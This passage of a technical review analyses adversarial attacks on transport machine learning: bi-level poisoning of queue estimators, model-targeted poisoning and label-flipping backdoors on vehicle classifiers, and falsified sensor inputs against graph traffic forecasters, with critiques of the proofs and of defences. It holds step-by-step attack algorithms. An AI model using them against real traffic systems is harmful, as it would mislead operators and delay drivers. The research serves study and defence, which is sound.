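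Dθ∗(x̄)(Δx) = lim [θ∗(x̄ + τΔx) − θ∗(x̄)]/τ, as τ falls to zero from above.

The semi-derivative doubles when Δx doubles, but it need not change sign when Δx is reversed. For G above, the semi-derivative at zero is 3 in the direction +1 and 1 in the direction −1. If the function has an ordinary derivative, the semi-derivative in each direction is that derivative multiplied by Δx, so the method includes the gradient as a special case. The attacker has to establish both Lipschitz continuity and the existence of the semi-derivative, because a Lipschitz function can oscillate faster and faster near a point while its slope stays bounded, and so have no semi-derivative there.

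K also matters to a defender, because it limits how far a small change in the data can move the model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for this property when designing a model, and revising the model if it lacks it. To demonstrate instability, they fitted a line to ten artificial points, two of them outliers, with a penalty on the coefficients. When they set the penalty to −90, moving one point by 1 changed the slope from 1,960 to −206. They acknowledge that nobody would use a negative penalty in practice, but it makes the instability easy to see.

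A Lipschitz continuous model can still be easy to attack. The queue model in the example is Lipschitz continuous, but a few altered delays can mislead it. Whether K is small enough to be reassuring depends on the budget ε and on how large an error matters to the people who use the estimate.

### Predicting how a constrained fit responds

The generalised implicit function theorem, from Rockafellar and Asen Dontchev's textbook, lets the attacker calculate the semi-derivative. Each constraint on the learner has the form gᵢ(x, θ) ≤ 0 or gᵢ(x, θ) = 0, and is active if its two sides are equal at the fitted parameters. The Lagrangian is the loss plus each constraint function times its multiplier. In the example with the slope held at −0.75, the multiplier of the upper bound is 10, because the loss would fall at a rate of 10 per unit if the slope could rise.

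The attacker checks the theorem's two conditions at the clean data. First, the gradients of the active constraints with respect to θ must be linearly independent. Second, the Lagrangian must curve upwards in every direction of θ that leaves the equality constraints and the active constraints with positive multipliers unchanged to first order. If both conditions hold, the learner has exactly one solution near the old one for every small change in the data. This solution is Lipschitz continuous in the data and has a semi-derivative in every direction.

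The queue model passes both tests. It passes the first because the slope can't equal two different bounds at once. If both bounds were active, the model would fail, since their gradients point in opposite directions. It passes the second because the squared error curves upwards in every direction, as long as the vehicles don't all arrive at the same moment.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the x + 2|x| example, both of the learner's constraints are active at zero and have the same gradient with respect to y, so the first condition fails, but the semi-derivatives still exist.

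To find the semi-derivative, the attacker solves an auxiliary problem, a simplified copy of the learner's problem around the current solution. It replaces the loss with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones. Its unknown is Δθ, the response of the fitted parameters to a data change Δx. The attacker minimises

½ Δθ·HΔθ − v·Δθ,

where H holds the second derivatives of the Lagrangian with respect to θ. The vector v is minus the mixed second derivatives, first with respect to θ and then x, multiplied by Δx. Without constraints, the solution is Δθ = H⁻¹v, which is the implicit gradient applied to Δx.

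The attacker can ignore an inactive constraint, because a tiny change won't make it active. For an equality constraint, or an active one with a positive multiplier, the attacker requires ∇gᵢ·Δθ + uᵢ = 0, which keeps the constraint active. Here uᵢ is the change in gᵢ that the new data cause directly. It is zero for the bounds on w, because they don't depend on the data. For an active constraint with a zero multiplier, the attacker requires only ∇gᵢ·Δθ + uᵢ ≤ 0, so the solution may stay on the boundary or move away from it.

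The example shows all of these cases. It is convenient to measure each arrival from the average arrival time of 20 seconds, giving a relative time s, and to write the line as d = m + ws, where m is the average delay. If the attacker raises one vehicle's delay by 1 second, the auxiliary problem is to minimise

100(Δw)² + ½(Δm)² − (s/5)Δw − (1/5)Δm.

In every case Δm = 0.2, because one of five delays has gone up by a second. The response of the slope depends on the bound:

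| Status of the upper bound on w | Raise the last delay | Raise the first delay | Lower the first delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Active, zero multiplier | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Active, positive multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kink is at the middle row, where raising the first delay makes the line steeper but lowering it by the same amount doesn't change the slope.

The attacker then uses the chain rule to convert the response into a change in the queue estimate, −Δm/w + mΔw/w². For the last vehicle in the clean data, this predicts that the estimate rises by 1 second for every second of added delay. Adding 5 seconds actually raised it by 5.7 seconds, so the attacker has to recalculate after each small step.

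One part of the published derivation is looser than the theorem. When a bound has a positive multiplier, Wang and colleagues allow two responses, one in which the slope changes and one in which it doesn't, and let the attacker use whichever has the larger effect. The auxiliary problem permits only the second. The directions they plotted after the bound became active were of the second kind, so the error probably had little effect on their main result.

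### The attack loop

The attacker applies the calculation repeatedly:

1. For each vehicle, find the change in its data that increases the attacker's objective fastest, using the semi-derivative.
2. Select the vehicle for which this rate is highest.
3. Move that vehicle's data a short distance in the chosen direction.
4. Refit the line to the altered data.

The loop ends when the objective barely improves or when the next step would break a constraint. The attacker can fix the step length in advance or search for a good one at each step. The method is a local search, like the 2012 attack on support vector machines.

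### What happened when the bound took effect

Wang and colleagues tested the loop on travel times from a real signalised intersection. As in the example, vehicles at the head and tail of the queue had much more influence than those in the middle. The attack flattened the fitted line by lowering points near the head and raising points near the tail. They also found in their analysis that an attack can have more effect on a vehicle whose delay lies far from the line.

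The researchers compared the attack with random noise and two gradient methods. Random noise had little effect. The classical gradient method chose vehicles at random and fell behind early. An improved version chose the most sensitive vehicle, as the new attack does, and did just as well until the 13th iteration (the 12th, according to the dissertation), when the slope reached its upper bound. The new attack then switched to raising delays and kept progressing, but more slowly, because shifting a line moves its zero point less than rotating it. The improved gradient method kept pushing vehicles near the head downwards, and around the 17th iteration its changes were reducing the error it was supposed to increase.

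The comparison clearly shows that an attacker who ignores an active constraint can choose the wrong direction, but it is weaker evidence that the attacker needs semi-derivatives. The gradient methods came from earlier work on regression without such constraints, and the researchers applied them without accounting for the bounds on the slope. A fairer comparison would use a gradient method that holds the slope at its bound and differentiates the remaining conditions, much as Mei and Zhu differentiated the equalities among the KKT conditions. That method would choose the same directions as the new attack except exactly at the kink, which the search passes through only briefly.

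A second test used vehicle trajectories from NGSIM, a large public dataset from the US Department of Transportation. The new attack again produced a larger error and kept working after the slope reached its bound. The gradient attack stopped before that point because its changes to the data had become too large. The choice of which vehicles to alter may explain this gap. Ignoring the bound can't explain it, because the two methods calculate the same directions while no bound is active.

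It is also unclear whether the bounds belong in the lower level. Wang describes the original queue model as an ordinary least-squares fit, and adds the bounds as part of the attack because an engineer would notice a queue that seemed to clear too quickly or too slowly. If the software restricts the slope, the formulation is right. If an engineer only checks whether the slope looks plausible, the bounds belong in the upper level as a condition for staying hidden. The fit would then have no kink, and an attacker could satisfy the bounds by restricting the changes to the data.

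### Defences that look for outliers

The researchers also tested TRIM and two older methods that make regression less sensitive to bad data. Huber regression gives large errors less weight than least squares does. RANSAC fits the model to many small random samples and keeps the fit that matches the most points. Wang and colleagues report that none of the three methods effectively identified the altered data or corrected the queue estimate.

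The five-vehicle example suggests one reason. After the attacker adds 5 seconds to the last vehicle's delay, the unrestricted line moves towards that vehicle and misses it by only 2 seconds. The line misses the fourth vehicle, whose data are genuine, by the same amount, so a filter that removes the vehicle with the largest error could discard either one. RANSAC could succeed in this case because the other four vehicles lie exactly on a line, but real delays are more scattered.

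The small number of points also helps the attacker. In a fit to five vehicles, each contributes a fifth of the average delay, and the first and last largely determine the slope. With fifty vehicles in a cycle, altering one would have much less effect, and the defender would have more genuine data to compare it with. The results are therefore most relevant where only a few vehicles report. There, a defender may do better with a separate source of data, and Wang's dissertation tests one such source, detectors wired into the road.

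### From a wrong queue to longer delays

Because a wrong estimate does harm only if it affects a decision, Wang and colleagues simulated an intersection with a max-pressure controller that relied on estimated queue lengths. This type of controller gives green time to the movements with the greatest imbalance between the queues before and after the junction. The attacker manipulated the estimate for the west–east approach.

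| Traffic demand | Change in average delay |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Medium | +8% |
| High | +15% |

At low demand no queue formed, so the attacker had nothing to exaggerate. As demand rises, the junction has less green time to spare, and giving too much to one approach delays traffic on the others more. The attack is therefore most harmful when the road is busy, which is also when drivers and engineers may be least surprised by extra delay.

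These figures come from one simulated junction, so they don't show how the delay would spread to neighbouring signals or whether drivers would choose other routes. They also depend on the controller. A controller that combined the estimate with counts from its own detectors might react less to the attack, and one that followed a fixed schedule would not react at all.

Risk depends on likelihood as well as harm, and analysts usually multiply the two, according to the transport survey by Wang and colleagues. The simulation measures harm but provides little evidence about likelihood, because the attack assumes full knowledge of the model and the data. Wang and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic in many cases. In live use, the attacker would need the reports from all the vehicles in a cycle, and would have to calculate and insert the changes before the software fitted its line. The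 loop is also a local search, so its result may not be the worst case. The researchers leave attacks through a surrogate model for future work.

### Convergence and models with several solutions

The 2025 follow-up moves from maximising an error to steering a model towards a chosen target, and includes a proof that the attack converges. G is the squared distance from the fitted parameters to the target. If the budget allows the attacker to reach the target, each step multiplies G by at most 1 − σ/L, where σ and L are lower and upper limits on how strongly G curves as the data change. With σ/L = 0.1, for example, ten steps would leave at most 35% of the original value of G.

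The proof requires G to be strongly convex in the data, which is what the attacker changes. Wang and colleagues consider this satisfied whenever the attacker uses a squared distance, but a squared distance is strongly convex in the model's parameters, not in the data. A strongly convex function can have only one minimum, whereas many datasets can produce the same model. In the three-point example, two different attacks both made the line flat, so the guarantee doesn't cover even this case. The attack may still reach its target in practice, as it did in the group's experiments on vehicle classifiers.

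Both papers assume that the learner has one solution, at least locally. For deep networks and some statistical models, the group plans to study the whole set of solutions S(x). This set is Lipschitz continuous around x̄ if every solution for the new data lies within K|x − x̄| of some solution for the old data. The learner that minimises (t² − x)², from the discussion of deep networks, does not meet this condition at x = 0. Its only solution there is t = 0, but for a slightly larger x its solutions are √x and −√x, which move away from zero faster than any fixed multiple of x.

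To measure how the set responds to a data change in the direction μ, Wang and colleagues propose the limit of

[S(x̄ + τμ) − S(x̄)]/τ

as τ shrinks to zero. This needs a careful definition of subtraction. Suppose the solutions are −1 and 1 and don't change at all. Subtracting each old solution from each new one gives −2, 0 and 2, and dividing by an ever smaller τ makes the non-zero values grow without limit. The usual remedy is to follow one solution at a time, which gives a rate of zero for both. An attacker who does this with a deep network still has to know, or guess, which solution training will reach.

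## Steering vehicle classifiers towards a chosen model

The attack on the queue estimate pushed the result as far from the truth as the budget allowed, but some attackers need a particular wrong result. An attacker who wants a classifier to label trucks as bikes gains little from a general fall in accuracy, because the extra errors may affect other vehicles. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker therefore first chooses the parameters that the learner should end up with, then looks for data that will produce them.

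### Why an attacker would choose the parameters first

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that attacks are easier to design when choosing a target model is separate from poisoning the data to steer the classifier towards it. The attacker's aim then affects only the choice of target, so one algorithm can serve many aims, such as lowering overall accuracy or causing errors for one group of people. Gradient attacks that pursue an aim directly often stop at poor local optima.

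Aiming for a well-chosen target model can also make an attack more damaging. Lu and colleagues examined an earlier attack that tried to raise the error of logistic regression on handwritten digits directly. It changed the weights by 2.45 times their original size but lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. Overwriting the weights with a change half their original size lowered accuracy by 22.6 points, so most of the first attack's change to the weights did little harm. Gradient Cancelling, aiming for a bad model with the same 3% of poisoned data, lowered accuracy by about 23 points when the pixel values had no limit.

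*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) extends the idea beyond classifiers, applying the same two steps to a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses target parameters to estimate how hard it is to make a model misclassify one test example, an estimate that could help defenders.

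### Which targets are attainable

An attacker can't produce some target models with any training set. Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if training on some dataset would produce it. Suppose a support vector machine minimises its average slack plus c times ½‖w‖². With all parameters at zero, every example has a slack of 1, so the objective is 1. The trained model's objective can't be higher, so ½‖w‖² can't exceed 1/c. If c = 0.01, the length of w is at most about 14, and a target with a longer w is unattainable.

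In the 2025 follow-up to their queue study, Wang and colleagues define an attainable target more narrowly, as one that some dataset within the attacker's budget produces. For example, an attacker who can move each of ten numbers by at most 1 can't move their average by more than 1. If the attacker can instead add as many numbers as they like, they can bring the average close to any value in the allowed range.

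### Adding the point with the greatest loss difference

The attacker in Suya and colleagues' method adds points one at a time:

1. Train the model on the clean data and the points added so far.
2. Find the point on which this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point and repeat.

The new point moves the learner towards the target model because the current model fits that point badly and the target fits it comparatively well. The loop ends when the largest difference in loss between the two models falls below a chosen threshold or the attacker has no points left to add.

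Suppose the learner takes the average of some values, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Four clean values have an average of 2, every value must lie between 0 and 10, and the attacker wants an average of 4. For a new value x, the loss difference is

(2 − x)² − (4 − x)² = 4x − 12,

which is largest at x = 10. Adding 10 raises the average to 3.6, and adding another 10 raises it to 4.67. The model has now overshot, so the largest difference is at x = 0, and adding 0 brings the average to exactly 4.

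Two values of 8 would also have worked, so the method used one point more than necessary. Suya and colleagues derived a lower bound that reveals how much room there is for improvement. If the target is the best fit to the clean and poisoned data together, no other model can have a smaller total loss. Any advantage that another model has on the clean data must be cancelled by the poisoned points, and each of them can contribute at most the largest loss difference. Leaving the penalty aside, the attacker therefore needs at least

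(clean loss of the target − clean loss of the other model) / (largest loss difference)

points. For the model with an average of 3.6, this is 5.76/4.96, or about 1.16, so one point can't be enough.

They also proved that the attack converges to any attainable target for convex losses with a suitable penalty. After T added points, the largest loss difference is at most roughly proportional to (log T)/T. Targets that already fit the clean data fairly well are easier to reach.

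The main test used census records of 15,682 people. The attacker wanted a support vector machine to classify everyone in a chosen low-income group as having a high income. For three such groups, adding between 1,866 and 2,163 points to the training data lowered accuracy on the group from 100% to 0.5% or less. An earlier model-targeted attack by Koh and colleagues left accuracy at 7 to 20% with the same number of points. The lower bounds on the number of points needed were 86 to 89% of the numbers used, so no attack could have reached the same models with far fewer. On two image tasks the bounds were only 47 to 79% of the numbers used, so a more efficient attack may exist. None of these tests included a defence.

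### Making two features count equally

Wang and colleagues chose a different kind of target for a support vector machine that separates cars from trucks. The classifier uses the variation in a vehicle's acceleration and in its deceleration, both calculated from GPS data. Training on clean data gave these features weights of −11.2 and −2.5, so the classifier relied mostly on acceleration. The attacker minimised (w₁ − w₂)² to make the two weights equal. Any model with equal weights meets this target, regardless of how large the weights are or where the boundary lies.

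The attacker could alter the features of existing vehicles but not their labels. Each value had to stay close to the original and within the range of the clean data. The search used the same semi-derivative loop as the queue attack. Slight changes to six points made the weights equal. On a plot with equal scales, that turns the boundary by about 32 degrees if both weights stay negative. Moving three points per step took fewer steps, while random noise had hardly any effect.

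A classifier with equal weights may still work well. The harm depends on how many vehicles it misclassifies, and Wang and colleagues don't give an error rate for the altered model. They expect false vehicle types to distort traffic estimates, since trucks and cars move differently and take up different amounts of road, but unlike with the queue attack, they did not simulate this.

The 2025 study repeated the experiment with trajectories from the NGSIM recordings of the US-101 highway. The support vector machine predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes from its sideways speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. On clean data, every lane change it predicted was real, and it found 93% of the lane changes that occurred. The weights were −7.64 and −13.34, and Wang and colleagues made them equal by slightly altering four points. This target was closer because the boundary only had to turn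 by about 15 degrees. The study again reports no accuracy for the altered model.

### Why the gradient attack stopped

In both experiments, a gradient attack progressed more slowly and stopped after a few steps. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, each point's gradient is the product of the point's weight αᵢ, its label and a vector computed only from the support vectors on the edge of the margin. If a step leaves no point on the edge, that vector and every gradient are zero, so the attack can't continue.

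The classifier still responds to the data, however. With one feature, C = 0.1, a negative example at −1 and a positive example at 1, training gives w = 0.2. Both examples lie inside the margin, with αᵢ = 0.1. Since w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, moving the positive example from 1 to 2 raises w to 0.3. The gradient that stalled omits this direct effect. Including it gives a gradient of 0.1, the same as the semi-derivative, so the experiment shows a fault in one formula rather than a general limit of gradient attacks.

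The same example is also a problem for the semi-derivative method. Here b can take any value from −0.8 to 0.8, because any change in b adds as much slack to one example as it removes from the other. The theorem behind the semi-derivative can't apply, since its conditions imply that the learner has only one solution nearby. Wang and colleagues argue that the theorem's curvature condition always holds for support vector machines, but their argument works only if at least one example is on the edge. The weight w is still unique, so an attack on the weights alone can continue. An attacker who wants to control where the boundary lies would also have to predict which b the software will return.

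### Nine hidden points or four obvious ones

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds vehicles to the car-and-truck data instead of altering them. Their method copies a real vehicle near the margin, moves the copy in the direction given by the semi-derivative until it reaches a limit, and then starts on another. It needed nine added vehicles to make the weights equal, while the method of Suya and colleagues needed four.

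The researchers then ran two anomaly detectors trained on clean data. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data, and an isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The detectors caught all four points from the greatest-loss method and none of the nine from the semi-derivative method.

The averaging example suggests a reason. The loss difference was always greatest at one end of the allowed range, so the attacker added 10, 10 and 0 even though 8 and 8 would have worked. But Suya and colleagues designed their attack for an adversary who can add any valid point and doesn't need to hide. They point out that a defence could restrict the search and so increase the number of points the attacker needs. A fairer comparison would limit both methods to points that the detectors accept and count how many each needs. The detectors also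 had clean data to learn from, which a road authority may not have if the attack began before it started checking.

### Testing the convergence theorem

The convergence proof in the 2025 study concerns G, the squared distance to the target, whose curvature is assumed to lie between σ and L. It arrives at

G(next) − G(best) ≤ (1 − σ/L) × [G(current) − G(best)].

To see why, let r be the fastest rate at which G can fall from the current data. If the curvature is at most L, a step of length r/L lowers G by at least r²/(2L). If the curvature is at least σ, the current gap between G and its minimum is at most r²/(2σ). Each step therefore removes at least a fraction σ/L of the gap.

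The printed theorem has the sign reversed. It puts G(best) − G(current) on the left and G(best) − G(clean) on the right. Neither difference can be positive, so the inequality sets a minimum on the remaining gap instead of a maximum. The proof makes the intended meaning clear, and correcting the sign fixes the statement.

The assumption about σ is a more serious problem, because different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose the learner takes the mean of two points, and G = (mean − target)². Raising one point and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the mean unchanged, so G is flat in that direction and no positive σ exists.

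This example meets a weaker condition that is enough for the proof, which uses strong convexity only to show that r² is at least 2σ times the gap. Some functions satisfy that inequality, called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, without being strongly convex. It requires G to have a steep enough slope wherever it is above its minimum. If the points are 2 and 4 and the target is 5, then G = 4 and r² = 8, so the inequality holds with σ replaced by 1. L is also 1, and a single step moves the points to 4 and 6, whose mean is 5. The condition can fail for other learners, for instance if the data stop influencing the model before it reaches the target, and the study doesn't check it for the vehicle classifiers.

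The proof also assumes that all the data move together in the best direction, while the algorithm moves one point at a time. Even for a smooth G, the best single point among n may account for only 1/n of r². The guaranteed reduction per step then falls to σ/(nL) of the gap, which is 0.1% for 100 points and σ/L = 0.1.

### Bounded curvature and kinks

The upper limit L is hard to reconcile with the kinks that motivated the method. The slope of G jumps at a kink, so the ratio of the change in slope to the change in the data grows without limit as the change in the data shrinks. If L has to bound this ratio on both sides of every point, the theorem excludes kinks, and an attacker could use the ordinary gradient.

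On a looser reading, the curvature only has to be bounded just ahead of each point in the direction of travel. This allows kinks, but the proof can fail when a step crosses one. For example, G = x²/2 + |x| has a kink at its minimum, x = 0. Its curvature is 1 everywhere else, so σ = 1 and L = 2 are valid limits on this reading, and each step should at least halve the gap. At x = 1/3 the slope is 4/3, so the step has length 2/3 and ends at x = −1/3, where G has the same value. The next step leads back to 1/3, so the search never gets closer to the minimum.

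This G is not a squared distance to an attainable target, as the theorem requires, but such a distance can behave badly too. Suppose the learner returns the parameters x₂ + |x₁| and x₁, and the target is zero for both. Then

G = (x₂ + |x₁|)² + x₁²,

which is strongly convex as long as x₂ can't be negative. With L = 6, a step from x₁ = 0.03 and x₂ = 3 raises G from 9.18 to 9.86.

An attacker can avoid such rises by shortening any step that fails to reduce G, but the theorem fixes the step length in advance. The two experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method works, although both used classifiers with only two features.

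### When wrong labels are enough

An attacker who can change labels may not need any of this calculation. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) attacked a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The data were about 9,600 recordings from junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% were of cars and fewer than 3% were of trucks. Dahme picked truck recordings at random from the training data and relabelled them as cars.

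| Labels changed | Share of dataset | Test trucks classed as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The attack results are averages over three random seeds. Overall accuracy barely moved because trucks are rare. If a class makes up 3% of the test data, misclassifying all of it can lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Dahme points out that the rarest classes are therefore the easiest to attack unnoticed, and that some of them matter a great deal for safety.

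The figure of 0.5% makes the attack look smaller than it was. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 changed labels affected about a quarter of them. The last row of the table can't be right as described, since 192 relabelled trucks is more than the set contained.

The unchanged accuracy is also puzzling. If the clean model had recognised nearly all the trucks, misreading 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either accuracy on other vehicles rose to compensate, or the clean model already recognised few trucks and mistook them for something other than cars. A program that always answered "car" would be right about 84% of the time, so the clean model could reach 87.6% and still fail often on the rare classes. Without the clean model's accuracy on trucks, it is hard to tell how much the attack changed.

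Dahme also tried a backdoor, adding a small bright square to the image of each relabelled sound. The trained network classified 94.9% of trucks as cars whether or not the square was present.

This attack suits someone who wants trucks to disappear from the counts and can edit the labels. It gives no control over the exact weights, and a defender can detect it by measuring accuracy separately for each class. Dahme also recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, so that any later change to a label stops the training. This would not detect labels that were already false when the fingerprint was taken.

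## Perturbing the inputs of a trained traffic forecaster

The attacks on vehicle classifiers change what a model learns. An attacker can also leave a trained model unchanged and falsify its input data. Several research groups have tried this on traffic forecasters, which predict speeds or flows over the next hour or so from recent road sensor readings. Navigation services and traffic managers act on such forecasts, so a false one may send drivers around a jam that doesn't exist.

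### How an error spreads between sensors

Most of the forecasters in these studies are graph neural networks. The graph links sensors that are close together or tend to behave alike. The network typically receives the last 12 readings from every sensor, an hour of data at five-minute intervals. Each graph layer combines a sensor's data with its neighbours' data, using weights fixed in training, and other layers model changes over time. Using neighbours' data helps because congestion moves along roads, so a queue at one sensor often means a slowdown at the next one upstream.

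The mixing also spreads errors. Suppose each layer averages a sensor's value with those of its two neighbours, on a long road where all traffic moves at 60 mph. If one sensor falsely reports 30, the first layer produces 50 at that sensor and at both neighbours. The second layer produces 50 at that sensor, 53.3 at its neighbours and 56.7 two sensors away, and the values further away stay at 60. Real networks use learned weights, which can amplify an error instead of diluting it.

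Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, proved that the effect of a false reading spreads across at most as many links as the forecaster has graph layers, usually no more than three. But some newer forecasters learn the links between sensors from data, so linked sensors may be far apart on the map.

### The training problem drops out

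Let X be the recent readings, Y the traffic that actually follows, and f the forecaster. The test-time attack is to

maximise L(f(X + δ, θ∗), Y) over all δ in Δ.

The parameters θ∗ are already fixed, so the attacker needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs, which standard software computes in one backward pass. If a forecast is 0.7 times a sensor's own reading plus 0.3 times its neighbour's, lowering the sensor's reading by 10 mph lowers the forecast by 7 mph and leaves both weights unchanged.

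In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) nevertheless write the attack with two levels. The lower level defines the model parameters θ∗ as the minimiser of the training loss, which doesn't depend on the perturbation δ. The model's owner therefore solves the lower level once, before the attack begins, and the attacker is left with an ordinary one-level problem.

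In their transport survey, Wang and colleagues classify this attack and the one by Zhu and colleagues as bi-level optimisation, although they also describe both as attacks on a model already in use. The grouping is defensible because the survey's framework also has to cover systems that refit on live data, like the queue estimator, and a common format makes it easier to compare attackers' goals and budgets. Outside transport, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also puts test-time and poisoning attacks into a single optimisation framework.

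But a reader who takes the label literally will overestimate how hard the forecasting attack is to compute, since it needs neither an implicit gradient nor retraining. They may also choose the wrong defence, because screening the training data does not stop false live readings. And they may miss a difference in how long the harm lasts. If the forecaster uses an hour of input, its forecasts recover within about an hour of the last false reading, whereas poisoned parameters remain until someone retrains the model on clean data.

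### When a second level returns

Liu and colleagues note that operators usually keep updating their forecasters, for example every hour. False readings may then enter the training data, and the attacker again has to predict the result of refitting the model.

Refitting a model on falsified inputs can reverse the attack's effect. Suppose a model forecasts the next speed as θ times the current reading, and training on a reading of 60 followed by a speed of 60 gave θ = 1. An attacker who reports 50 instead of 60 gets a forecast of 50, which is too low. If the true speed is then 60 and the operator refits the model by least squares to both pairs, θ rises to about 1.08. The next accurate reading of 60 produces a forecast of about 65, which is too high. If the attacker also falsifies the later reading to 50, both pairs fit θ = 1, so refitting leaves it unchanged. An attacker who wants a lasting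 effect therefore has to plan the inputs and the later readings together.

A second level also appears in adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on attacked inputs:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(f(X + δ, θ), Y) over all δ in Δ.

In adversarial training, the learner is the leader in the bi-level problem, with the attacker as follower. In practice, the software attacks the current model, trains the model for one step on the altered inputs, and repeats.

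### Which sensors to falsify

Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter the readings of a tenth of the sensors. Their method ranks sensors by saliency, meaning how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each sensor's readings, and chooses a new set as traffic changes. Because the attacker can't know future speeds, the method uses the model's own forecast, with a little noise added, in place of the true values. It then changes the chosen readings in five steps, each in the direction that increases the loss.

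The tests used two public datasets that later researchers also adopted: PEMS-BAY, with 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and METR-LA, with 207 in Los Angeles County. Against Graph WaveNet, a widely used forecaster, the attack raised the average error in the Bay Area from 2.0 to 6.1 mph. The paper reports this as a 67.8% degradation because it divides the increase by the error after the attack. Relative to the original error, the increase is about 210%. In Los Angeles, the error rose at most from 6.4 to 7.9 mph.

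Saliency contributed little to this. With randomly chosen sensors and the rest of the method unchanged, the Bay Area error still reached 5.9 mph.

Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of sensors mattered much more, probably because their sensors had different costs. They treated the choice as a knapsack problem, in which each sensor has a cost and a benefit and the attacker has a fixed budget. This problem is NP-hard even though it has only one level, so they used a greedy method that picks the sensors with the largest estimated effect per unit of cost. A sensor's cost was its number of links, so a method that avoided well-connected sensors could attack more sensors within the budget. In Los Angeles, the greedy method changed predicted speeds by 4 to 13 km/h on average across the network, depending on the forecaster, compared with 1 to 2 km/h for random choice. The selected sensors were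 scattered over the city, as expected if each affects only its surroundings.

### Attacking an unknown model

The attacker in Zhu and colleagues' study does not have the model's parameters and estimates the gradient by querying the model. In each round, the attacker makes one query with every altered reading shifted slightly up or down at random, makes a second with each shifted the opposite way, and compares the two forecasts. Two queries are enough for an estimate however many readings are altered, but the estimate is noisy, and the main attack ran for 30,000 rounds, or 60,000 queries. An attacker could not submit that many altered inputs to a public service that publishes one forecast every few minutes from its own sensors.

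An attacker can collect a traffic forecaster's outputs and train a surrogate model to reproduce them. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, Poudel and Li (2021) queried each forecaster with 9,157 inputs from 150 Los Angeles sensors and trained a network of a type used for images as its surrogate. They then used the surrogates to compute false sensor readings and fed these to the original forecasters. An attacker who could only observe hourly forecasts would need more than a year to collect as many examples.

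The transferred attack raised the error of two graph networks by 26% and 54%. It raised linear regression's error by only 2.5% and didn't affect a historical average, which ignores current readings. The more affected graph network was still more accurate after the attack, with an error of 1,186, than linear regression was without one, at 1,870. A historical average also can't respond to a crash that happened ten minutes ago.

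Liu and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the model. With full knowledge of the model, their attack raised the Bay Area error from 2.03 to 6.47 mph. With a different type of forecaster as a surrogate, it raised the error from 1.98 to 4.56 mph, an increase about 58% as large. This percentage depends on the pair of models. Cinà and colleagues report that poisoning attacks transfer better when the surrogate is about as complex as the target.

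### A false slowdown instead of a small change

Liu and colleagues also found that adversarial training cut the error under attack from about 6.2 to 2.5 mph while raising the error on clean data by less than 0.1, though the comparison used four simpler ways of choosing sensors, not saliency. Results like this suggested that operators could make forecasters robust by training them on attacks. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (July 2026), Zhang argues that this apparent robustness depends on assuming an unrealistic attacker.

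Zhang objects, among other things, to the usual perturbation budget, |δ| ≤ ε for every reading, which comes from image classification, where a small change escapes the human eye. Someone who controls a road sensor can make it report any value in its range, and the size of the change matters less than whether the result is believable. A single sensor reading 20 mph among neighbours reading 65 looks broken, while a whole stretch that slows gradually to 50 looks like the start of the rush hour. The older budgets also weren't always small, since Liu and colleagues allowed changes of up to half the full range of speeds.

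The other main objection is to measuring an attack's success by the average error across the network. An attacker who wants to clear a route or divert drivers from it needs wrong forecasts for just a few sensors. An extra error of 10 mph at 5 of 325 sensors raises the network average by only 0.15 mph, so an operator who watches the average may miss it.

Zhang's attacker sees only some of the sensors and has to fill in the rest. The simplest method chooses the missing values that make linked sensors differ as little as possible. If two unseen sensors lie between readings of 60 and 30, for instance, it fills in 50 and 40. The attacker then trains a surrogate forecaster on public data and searches for false readings that minimise

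(distance of the target forecasts from a chosen jam speed) + λ₁‖δ‖₁ + λ₂R₁ + λ₃R₂.

The term ‖δ‖₁ is the total size of the changes, and it encourages the attacker to leave most readings unchanged. R₁ adds up the gaps between each reading and the average of its neighbours. R₂ adds up |z₃ − 2z₂ + z₁| over every three successive readings from a sensor, so a steady decline of 60, 57, 54 adds 0 and a sudden one of 60, 60, 54 adds 6. These terms are penalties, not limits, so the search can still produce an implausible pattern if it moves the forecast enough.

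By default, the attacker controls a connected corridor of five target sensors and all their immediate neighbours. That may be more than the "few" sensors in Zhang's threat model. A sensor has 14 neighbours on average in the Los Angeles graph that Zhu and colleagues used.

### What the false slowdown did

Zhang tested five forecasters on the Bay Area and Los Angeles data and on PeMS-D4, which contains traffic flows from 307 sensors. A conventional attack with a fixed budget raised Graph WaveNet's error on a Bay Area corridor from 1.9 to 6.1 mph, while the false slowdown raised it to 41.1 mph. The false slowdown was the stronger attack in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and data, but it also had no size limit and controlled extra sensors, so its realistic shape doesn't explain the gap.

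Some of these errors are too large to come from plausible predictions. One forecaster's average error in Los Angeles was 105 mph, which is possible only if some predicted speeds were negative or far above anything on the road. A simple check on the output would catch such speeds.

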